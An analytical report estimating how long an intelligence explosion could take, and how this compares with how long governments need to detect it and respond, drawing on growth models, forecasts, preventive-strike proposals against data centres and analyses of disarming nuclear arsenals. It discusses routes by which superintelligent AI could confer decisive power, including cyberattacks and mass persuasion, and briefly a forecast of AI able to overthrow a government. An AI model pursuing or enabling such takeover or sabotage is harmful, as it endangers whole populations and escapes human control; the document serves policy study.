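# Warning time versus time to decisive advantage under fast AI takeoff

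## The two intervals and the terms needed to compare them

Suppose an intelligence service reports to its head of government that AI research in a rival state now runs without people, and that the rival's AI is improving faster every month. The head of government asks how long is left before the rival holds an advantage that nobody can undo. The government must also know how long it needs to check the report, choose a response and carry it out. If that takes longer than the time left, even a strong response fails.

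No government has yet faced this situation, so estimates of the first interval come from forecasts of AI progress, and estimates of the second come from the record of how governments decided on and carried out past attacks. Comparing the two requires defining when each starts and ends, because two people who both speak of "six months' warning" can mean quite different things.

### From automated research to decisive advantage

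Much of the public debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level. A narrower threshold, *automated AI research*, matters more for warning time. It means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, with little or no human labour. An AI could reach that threshold while still being poor at, say, surgery or courtroom argument, and a state watching for AGI would then miss it.

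In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed would, on paper, supply the labour of a million researchers. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, because extra researchers do not bring extra chips and experiments take time to run. But they note that even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

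An *intelligence explosion* is the accelerating progress that results when automated research lets each generation of AI speed up work on the next. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon outstrip people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described a machine redesigning itself in rapid cycles. Rendall and colleagues explain that this feedback can run through AI software, better chips, or the capacity to make chips in quantity. Automating research leads to an explosion only if the cycles run fast enough and progress does not level off early.

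As of late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, though people still direct it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the feedback loop have arguably begun. The research group Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models are months ahead of China's.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. It is called fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years. Forecasters disagree about which to expect.

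The end point is harder to define. A *decisive advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Because nuclear weapons make such a lead hard to achieve, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most confrontations, for instance by crippling their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but it would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat, perhaps because it could locate every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down whatever they fired. Only a strategic monopoly meets the definition of a decisive advantage.

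Analysts disagree about whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists reasons for doubt: nuclear command systems can stay physically cut off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it, perhaps dozens of warheads. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, raises a more general difficulty in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth and power at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it may fail to. The decisive advantage may therefore come long after the AI that was supposed to deliver it, or not at all. A frightened government may act before it knows whether the advantage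 will come. Rendall and colleagues observe that worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the worries were unjustified.

People often confuse two kinds of first strike. A *preemptive attack* is a strike against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack, as when a defender fires on an army massing at its border. A *preventive attack* is meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack from that rival is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of preventive thinking from the nuclear age: Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. An attack on a rival's AI programme to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage would also be preventive. But a fast takeoff would give the attack some of the urgency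 of preemption, because the shift in power that the attacker fears might be months away instead of years.

### The time budget

The *detection lag* is the time between the start of the intelligence explosion and the moment another state obtains credible evidence of it. That state's *response time* is how long it then takes to verify the evidence, decide what to do, and carry out the action. The *last workable moment*, measured from the start of the explosion, is the latest time at which outside action could still prevent the decisive advantage. It may come well before the advantage itself, since the rival might, for example, move copies of its AI out of reach long before it dominates anyone.

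*Warning time* runs from detection to the decisive advantage. It is the natural answer to "how long is left?", and it is too generous, because whatever lies beyond the last workable moment is of no use. What the government can actually spend is its *usable warning time*:

usable warning time = time to the last workable moment − detection lag

The *margin* then tells whether action comes in time:

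margin = usable warning time − response time

A negative margin means the action comes too late. If detection comes after the last moment when the action could work, the usable warning time is negative and deciding faster cannot help.

The invented numbers below show how the parts interact. In the slower case, the rival reaches a decisive advantage after twelve months, and the last workable moment falls at month 8. The other state takes five months to notice, one to verify, one to decide and half a month to act. In the faster case, everything on the rival's side takes half as long. Detection time is also halved, which is a generous assumption. The response takes as long as before, because faster computers in the rival state do not make ministers and armed forces work faster.

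| Moment | Slower case (month) | Faster case (month) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion starts | 0 | 0 |
| Detection | 5 | 2.5 |
| Evidence verified | 6 | 3.5 |
| Decision made | 7 | 4.5 |
| Action complete | 7.5 | 5 |
| Last workable moment | 8 | 4 |
| Decisive advantage | 12 | 6 |

In the slower case the usable warning time is three months and the response takes two and a half, so the state has half a month to spare. In the faster case the warning time is three and a half months, but only a month and a half of it is usable, so the same response would come a month too late to prevent the decisive advantage. A state that compared its response time with the full warning time would wrongly conclude that it could act in time, because the response would still come a month before the decisive advantage.

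A real government would have no such table. It would know when its evidence arrived but not when the explosion began, and it would have to guess the last workable moment from what it could learn about a technology its rival was hiding. Even the zero point may be unclear. CNAS allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. The response can also take less time than the sum of its steps, because some steps can overlap. For example, a state can ready its forces while analysts are still checking the evidence.

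### How the question reached policymakers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, made the question prominent. They argue that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Rivals would have a motive whether the leading state kept control of its AI or lost it, since either outcome endangers them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and they suggest ways to keep it stable, including clear escalation ladders and data centres far from cities. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear threats deter because a state can retaliate after it has been attacked, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival has won. MAIM therefore depends on a positive margin, and whether rivals would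 have one is disputed.

People close to American policy have begun to rehearse this kind of decision in the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants work through a scenario under a simulated National Security Advisor. The scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Another RAND report in the series describes the setting as a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The participants have to recommend what the government should do.

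Stokes's report of 27 August 2026 assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when that will happen. It follows the rivalry between the United States and China through four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it. One of the nine recommendations in CNAS's summary is a scenario exercise on stopping China from developing AGI, which would "test when and how the United States might intervene". Another is a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Such tracking would shorten the detection lag in the time budget.

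None of the nine recommends bombing, but Stokes discusses force as an option, including strikes on data centres before China has AGI. He calls this the most dangerous choice and the one most likely to lead to war, a judgement that the French technology site Developpez quotes in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

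At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. In his view, working through the details early would let policymakers reason from the nature of the technology to policy, as their predecessors did with nuclear weapons. This preparation bears directly on response time, because a government that has already decided what would count as sufficient evidence has less to debate when the evidence arrives.

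The headlines simplified Stokes's position. Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A week later, Collins (2026) omitted it in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which presented the bombing as Stokes's instruction. The OECD's AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents and hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), also recorded a proposal for strikes.

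That version also appeared in Chinese. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title calls the idea extremely reckless. The article accused Stokes of pushing technological competition to the brink of armed conflict. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that any such strike would risk war between two nuclear powers. The article conceded that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but argued that airing the idea in public was enough to poison the atmosphere.

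## How long an intelligence explosion could take

The time budget starts with an estimate of how long the intelligence explosion would take. Published estimates of the time from automated AI research to superintelligence run from days to many years, and some researchers doubt that AI would get there quickly. Researchers disagree about a few quantities, and a simple growth model shows how each one affects the timing.

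### The feedback loop

Developers improve AI by adding compute (processing power from specialised chips) and by improving software, which here includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Adding compute is slow because it requires making chips and building data centres. Better software can run on chips developers already have, so most analyses of a fast intelligence explosion focus on software.

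Suppose a company has handed all its research to AI. The AI researchers find a way to do the same work with half the compute. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If they find it sooner than the last one, progress is accelerating.

Two effects slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Doubling the workforce also does not double the work done in a day, because some of the work overlaps and some steps have to wait for others. The loop accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to overcome both effects.

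### Doubling times and the parameter r

Economists use such models for technological progress in general. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied one to AI for the research organisation Forethought and argued that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated how fast such an explosion would go and where it would stop, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

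The central parameter is *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research input to date doubles. Software has doubled when its improvement is worth as much as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Take r = 2. One doubling of cumulative research gives two doublings of software, so a single doubling of software needs only 1.41 times the cumulative research. The next doubling then takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one did. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71%, of the time. With r = 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, and a workforce of twice the size needs twice as long for it. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the series run as follows:

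| Doubling of software | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 200 days | 100 days | 71 days |
| Third | 400 days | 100 days | 50 days |
| Fourth | 800 days | 100 days | 35 days |
| Fifth | 1,600 days | 100 days | 25 days |
| All five | 8.5 years | 500 days | 281 days |

In the r = 2 column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take only 341 days, which in theory would make software infinitely good. In the r = 0.5 column, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

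The table leaves out the friction in a large workforce. Davidson and Houlden include it through a second parameter, *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The table uses p = 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, because researchers get in one another's way and because about half of software progress depends on experiments. At this lower value, progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but the change is more gradual. With r = 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, instead of 71%.

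The philosopher Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from the standard equation, in which an AI's capability A grows at the rate kAʳ, so his r is an exponent. Growth is faster than exponential when r exceeds 1 under both definitions, but the values are not interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.05 in Ord's equation.

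### From r to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden measure from the point when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. In their model, software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because the number of experiments does not grow with the labour. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario expected overall AI progress to speed up by between 2 and 20 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 for software, with a median of 8. By their measure, software had recently been doubling every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days.

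Davidson and Houlden base their value for r on limited data. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to about 4 because efficient training also allows more capable models, and because developers make further gains after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2 because the stock of chips would no longer be growing, so researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware has offered, and because returns tend to worsen as software approaches its limits. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this estimate gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. Since the adjustments are large and rest on judgement, the estimate is too uncertain to establish whether r is above or below 1.

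Whether the loop speeds up or slows down matters less in the first year than one might expect. If r stayed at 0.8, each doubling would take 5% longer than the last. Starting from an 11-day doubling, software would still double 19 times in that year, compared with four in an ordinary year. A rival could therefore gain several years of software progress even while the loop was slowing down.

The remaining parameter is how far software can improve before it hits a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the first AI to automate research would take about 10²⁸. AI would then have to become roughly 10,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as people do. They think the limit lies well beyond human efficiency, partly because the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in those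 30 years, so it may be badly undertrained. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They call this their most uncertain input, and the gains would far exceed any on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

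| AI progress at the recent rate | Within four months | Within one year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 40% | about 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 10% | about 20% |

Putting only the median values into the equations gives a rough middling case. The time software takes to double falls from 11 days to just under 10 by the ninth doubling, then rises as software nears its limit, reaching about a month by the end of the year. Software doubles about 26 times in that year. Because software had supplied only half of recent AI progress, those 26 doublings are equivalent to a little over three years of that progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

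Three years' worth of progress would probably not be enough for superintelligence, on Davidson and Houlden's rough figures. They put an AI researcher far beyond the best human at about six years of progress above the starting point, and suggest that superintelligence in every field might take another four. In a year, the middle case gets about halfway to the superhuman researcher, and only the fastest fifth of cases reach superintelligence. The model holds compute constant, so new chips arriving during the year would add to this progress.

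Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the process to understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or take legal advice. Such pauses would make a developer take longer, but a foreign government could hardly count on them if it believed its rival was racing.

### Too few chips for experiments

With 900 times as much labour on the same chips, very little compute remains for testing each idea. How much this slows progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. If progress needs labour and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, the explosion stalls almost at once, however many AI researchers there are.

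There is little evidence on how long an intelligence explosion could take. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, asked AI researchers how they would fare with a tenth of their compute, and they thought they would make progress 40% more slowly. This suggests people can adapt to scarce compute, but it is a guess about a tenfold cut, and automated research would involve a much larger one.

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineers and runs faster and in many copies. In the median forecast, an AI far better than any human at AI research follows eight months later, and superintelligence in every cognitive domain five months after that. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this would compress ten years of progress into 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of progress even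 faster than that.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since become less confident of such speed. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) concentrates on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. If experiments are scarce, faster programming soon stops helping and better choices matter more. In the older model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so the company would need more chips to keep going. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

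Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire programming staff. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and 43% within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and manufacture, an effect the model leaves out.

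### The time a training run takes

The r = 2 column in the worked example reaches infinity within a year only because the doublings can keep getting shorter without limit. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because a company that uses one model to develop a better one must then train the new model. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*. If generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite no matter how much each generation adds.

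Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time, and their gains add up without limit. The gain per generation can be small, and can even decrease. A 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In this model, AI takes over chip development, and each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. In practice, the time needed to produce a new generation of chips would stop shrinking long before that.

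The feedback loops in AI development vary greatly in length. An AI can redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the short loops to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes over research, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the time between AI generations stops falling, and then level off.

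Forecasters differ over how much retraining slows an explosion. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which part of each software improvement goes into making training runs shorter, so that training keeps up with everything else. Their results barely changed, but they set no minimum length for a training run, and Ord's argument depends on there being one. When the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading developer's training runs in mid-2026, its simulated takeoffs became somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also set a minimum of six months on a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for delays that the model might not include.

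A minimum generation time makes an explosion lasting days hard to believe, since the AI would have to redesign and retrain itself within hours. But it does not guarantee a slow explosion, and Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, could be dangerously fast.

Ord also shows why the remaining time would be hard to predict from measurements of growth. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Capability could be on course to reach infinity in a finite time, or the same pattern could continue forever without reaching it. The outcome depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, so a few months of measurements cannot confirm or rule out either possibility. Even the rival's own engineers might not know how long their intelligence explosion would last.

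### The sceptics

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. Rendall and colleagues list the article among what might be the strongest sceptical pieces. Thorstad argues partly that ideas get harder to find. The growth models already allow for this, so the dispute is about how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the data on that are poor. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, which is not far above 1, the value above which progress accelerates.

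Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, has doubted that the loop would run for long. He and Matthew Barnett wrote in 2025 that they did not expect a software explosion to improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that the algorithms for the main training run improve tenfold about every two years, so that improvement would equal roughly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The show notes for Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025) reported that Erdil and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

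Erdil's view has changed since then. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two did not consider the gap very large and agreed that society needs a plan in either case. Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040, so a long wait is more likely on that view.

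Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, wrote a well-known argument for slow takeoff. He now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The remaining automation of research and the intelligence explosion would both have to happen within that year.

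AI researchers more widely were divided even before the recent advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed them on the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer gave a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an explosion more likely than not this century and think it could start within a decade. They also expect a century's worth of technological progress in ten years if there is no agreement to slow down. That forecast covers technology in general and is compatible with a takeoff lasting either months or several years.

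### The range of estimates

The fastest estimates are the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion might take years or only seconds. He based this on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. A year later, Bostrom was uncertain but thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible. Neither had data from today's AI systems, and forecasts that use such data mostly give months or years.

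The estimates in the table do not all cover the same interval. *AI 2027* and Lifland start at automated programming, before AI has taken over choosing experiments, so their estimates would be somewhat shorter if they started at fully automated research. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil count from November 2026 and include the time needed to finish automating research. None of the intervals extends to a decisive advantage.

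| Who | Interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2013) | The explosion as a whole | Anything from seconds to years |
| Bostrom (2014) | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Days or weeks plausible |
| Davidson and Houlden | Automated research to AI ten years further on, roughly superintelligence | About 10% within four months, 20% within a year |
| Christiano (2026) | November 2026 to superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
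| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median of about 13 months |
| Kokotajlo (2026) | November 2026 to AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland (2025) | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% within one year, 60% within three |
| Erdil (2026) | November 2026 to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
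| Erdil and Barnett (2025) | Software explosion after automated research | Stalls after roughly a tenfold gain in algorithms |

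## From better AI to a decisive advantage, and when it becomes too late to stop

The takeoff forecasts stop at superintelligence, which is still only software in a data centre. To impose its will on other states, its owner has to use that software to break into their systems, sway their people, direct its own forces, build new weapons or expand its industry. The resulting delay between superintelligence and a decisive advantage depends mostly on how much physical equipment the owner needs.

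### Five routes from AI to power

Cyber operations are the fastest route because they need no new hardware, and AI is speeding up attackers. A report of October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that AI could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The pace then depends on how quickly victims install updates. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems can go without them for years or even decades, sometimes because the operator cannot interrupt service and sometimes because the software's developer has gone out of business.

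Disabling a whole country is much harder than damaging its power grid. The political scientist Alex Weisiger notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that no cyberattack has ever disabled a country, even in Ukraine, where Russia has strong reasons to try. James Fearon, another political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an attack on military communications would disable them only temporarily. To disarm the victim permanently, the attacker would then have to bomb it or overthrow its government.

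Persuasion also needs little hardware, but it works only as fast as people change their minds and act. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. Weisiger adds that people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may resist more stubbornly. Propaganda could therefore weaken a rival without giving anyone control of that rival.

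An AI could work through far more military options than a human staff and choose among them in minutes, but even the best option might still be a gamble, as many great victories were. Weisiger gives the example of the German conquest of France in 1940, when French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. The opponent can also make itself unpredictable, for instance by tossing a coin to decide where to attack, as Fearon suggests. And in a war between advanced armies, weapons do not survive long at the front, so however fast the AI plans, the army can fight only as fast as its factories replace what it loses.

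The pace of weapons development depends on how quickly and cheaply designers can test ideas. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives code-breaking as an example. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and around a million dollars to produce one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. A new missile, by contrast, needs materials, test flights, a production line and trained crews. Fearon stresses that people and organisations also have conflicting interests in the thousands of small decisions along the way, and that no amount of intelligence removes these conflicts.

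AI could still make weapons much cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration and sales another 21–22%, and AI might do nearly all of this work. But even if both costs fell to zero, the cost of rockets would fall only by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and assembly. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because a device that helps a satellite determine its orientation can sell for over $100,000 when its components cost a few thousand.

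Industrial growth is the slowest route because it requires power plants, factories and machines to run them, but it may matter most. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, slow progress in robotics would hold back even a state with far better AI. Fearon similarly suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which he regards as more a political and organisational task than a technical one.

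### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Even overwhelming industrial superiority has not let any state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very secure against an American invasion. This security comes from a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb an attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities. A state that wants a decisive advantage has to take this ability away from every nuclear-armed rival.

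Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do so in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy all the weapons before anyone fires them, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

To destroy the weapons, an attacker must first find the submarines. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. One missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time between the 1960s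 and the 1980s, but never good enough to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look more vulnerable, because AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of satellite images for them. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that a country could cheaply make the search much harder, for example by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the launchers faster.

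An attack on command systems would be meant to block the order to retaliate. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead.

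A missile defence has less than half an hour to track incoming missiles, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy put the cost of a proposed American defence at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That system might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

### Fearon's argument and the case against it

Fearon argues that AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to overcome these obstacles. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. If an attacker must destroy 100 submarines and launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each target. These numbers are invented, and a flaw common to all the attacks could make the odds worse. An AI could calculate the odds for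 a real arsenal, but its owner would have no way to check them before risking its cities. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

Fearon also argues that the defender will respond. It can add decoys, move submarines into large inland lakes, or choose delivery methods that missile defences cannot stop. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently out of concern about American missile defence. Such measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks there might then be worse problems than nuclear weapons.

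Hendrycks and colleagues think a strategic monopoly is possible. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so an owner whose first method failed could soon try others, including some nobody has yet imagined. They do not explain in detail how any of these methods would work, and they acknowledge that the American attempt to build a missile shield in the 1980s failed despite heavy spending.

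Pimpale's mechanism depends on what each side must pay to counter the other's latest purchase. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence will go bankrupt first. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage reverses. The leading state could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles and submarines, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it. This answers part of Fearon's argument, because countermeasures protect a state only if it can afford to keep producing them, but it does not solve the problem of testing.

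Much therefore depends on which side can adapt faster, and official weapons programmes are slow. Generous and colleagues report that even modest modifications to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Most estimates of takeoff length range from months to a few years, so a warhead programme started on the day of detection would probably finish long after takeoff. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who generally expect deterrence to survive, regard a fast takeoff as the main reason it might not.

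But decoys and nets take far less than a decade. Generous and colleagues also favor developing a wide variety of delivery methods over repairing the existing arsenal, and note that the United States has already developed many that it never deployed. They warn that diversifying in this way could set off an arms race. The attacker faces delays too, because it has to manufacture satellites, drones and interceptors. If disarming a nuclear power takes large numbers of them, a decisive advantage would probably come years after superintelligence, even if superintelligence itself took only months to develop. An attack on command networks could come sooner, but the attacker could not test it on the real networks without appearing to start a war.

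### When stopping the rival becomes impossible

A rival's AI programme may become impossible to stop well before it produces superintelligence, so a long delay between superintelligence and a decisive advantage may not give others time to stop it. At first, the rival might be training its best AI in a few large data centres that an attacker could find and damage. Once the AI is trained, the rival can copy its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, to other sites. Destroying the original data centres would then interrupt further training but would not remove the AI. Pimpale therefore thinks that sabotage or strikes on data centres would work only before the rival has trained sufficiently capable systems.

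The owner can also spread out its computing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and methods for training across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so attacks could slow AI progress but not stop it for good. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, the political scientist Karl Mueller discusses hardening and concealing AI facilities so that attackers expect to fail. A state that feared an attack would have good reason to start this work before its intelligence explosion.

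AI may also stop rivals from covertly sabotaging the leading developer. If it helps defenders more than attackers, the leader could find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before a slower rival could use them. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help defenders or attackers more in the long run, but the leader would be the first to use the better AI for defence.

A state that can no longer stop a rival's AI programme may still be able to prevent the decisive advantage if it has nuclear weapons. It can make its arsenal harder to destroy, or threaten war if the rival deploys the means to disarm it. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the winner is the side willing to accept more risk, not the stronger side. A state that expects permanent subjugation might accept a very high risk of war. In that case, it could still prevent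 the advantage until it can no longer count on its deterrent, which could be long after the rival built superintelligence.

| The rival's position | Attack on the AI programme | Protecting one's own nuclear deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its best AI in a few known data centres | Could stop or delay it | Possible |
| Has copied the weights and dispersed its computing | Could only slow it | Possible |
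| Has superintelligence but cannot disarm other nuclear powers | Probably too late | Possible, but increasingly expensive |
| Can reliably disarm other nuclear powers | Too late | Too late |

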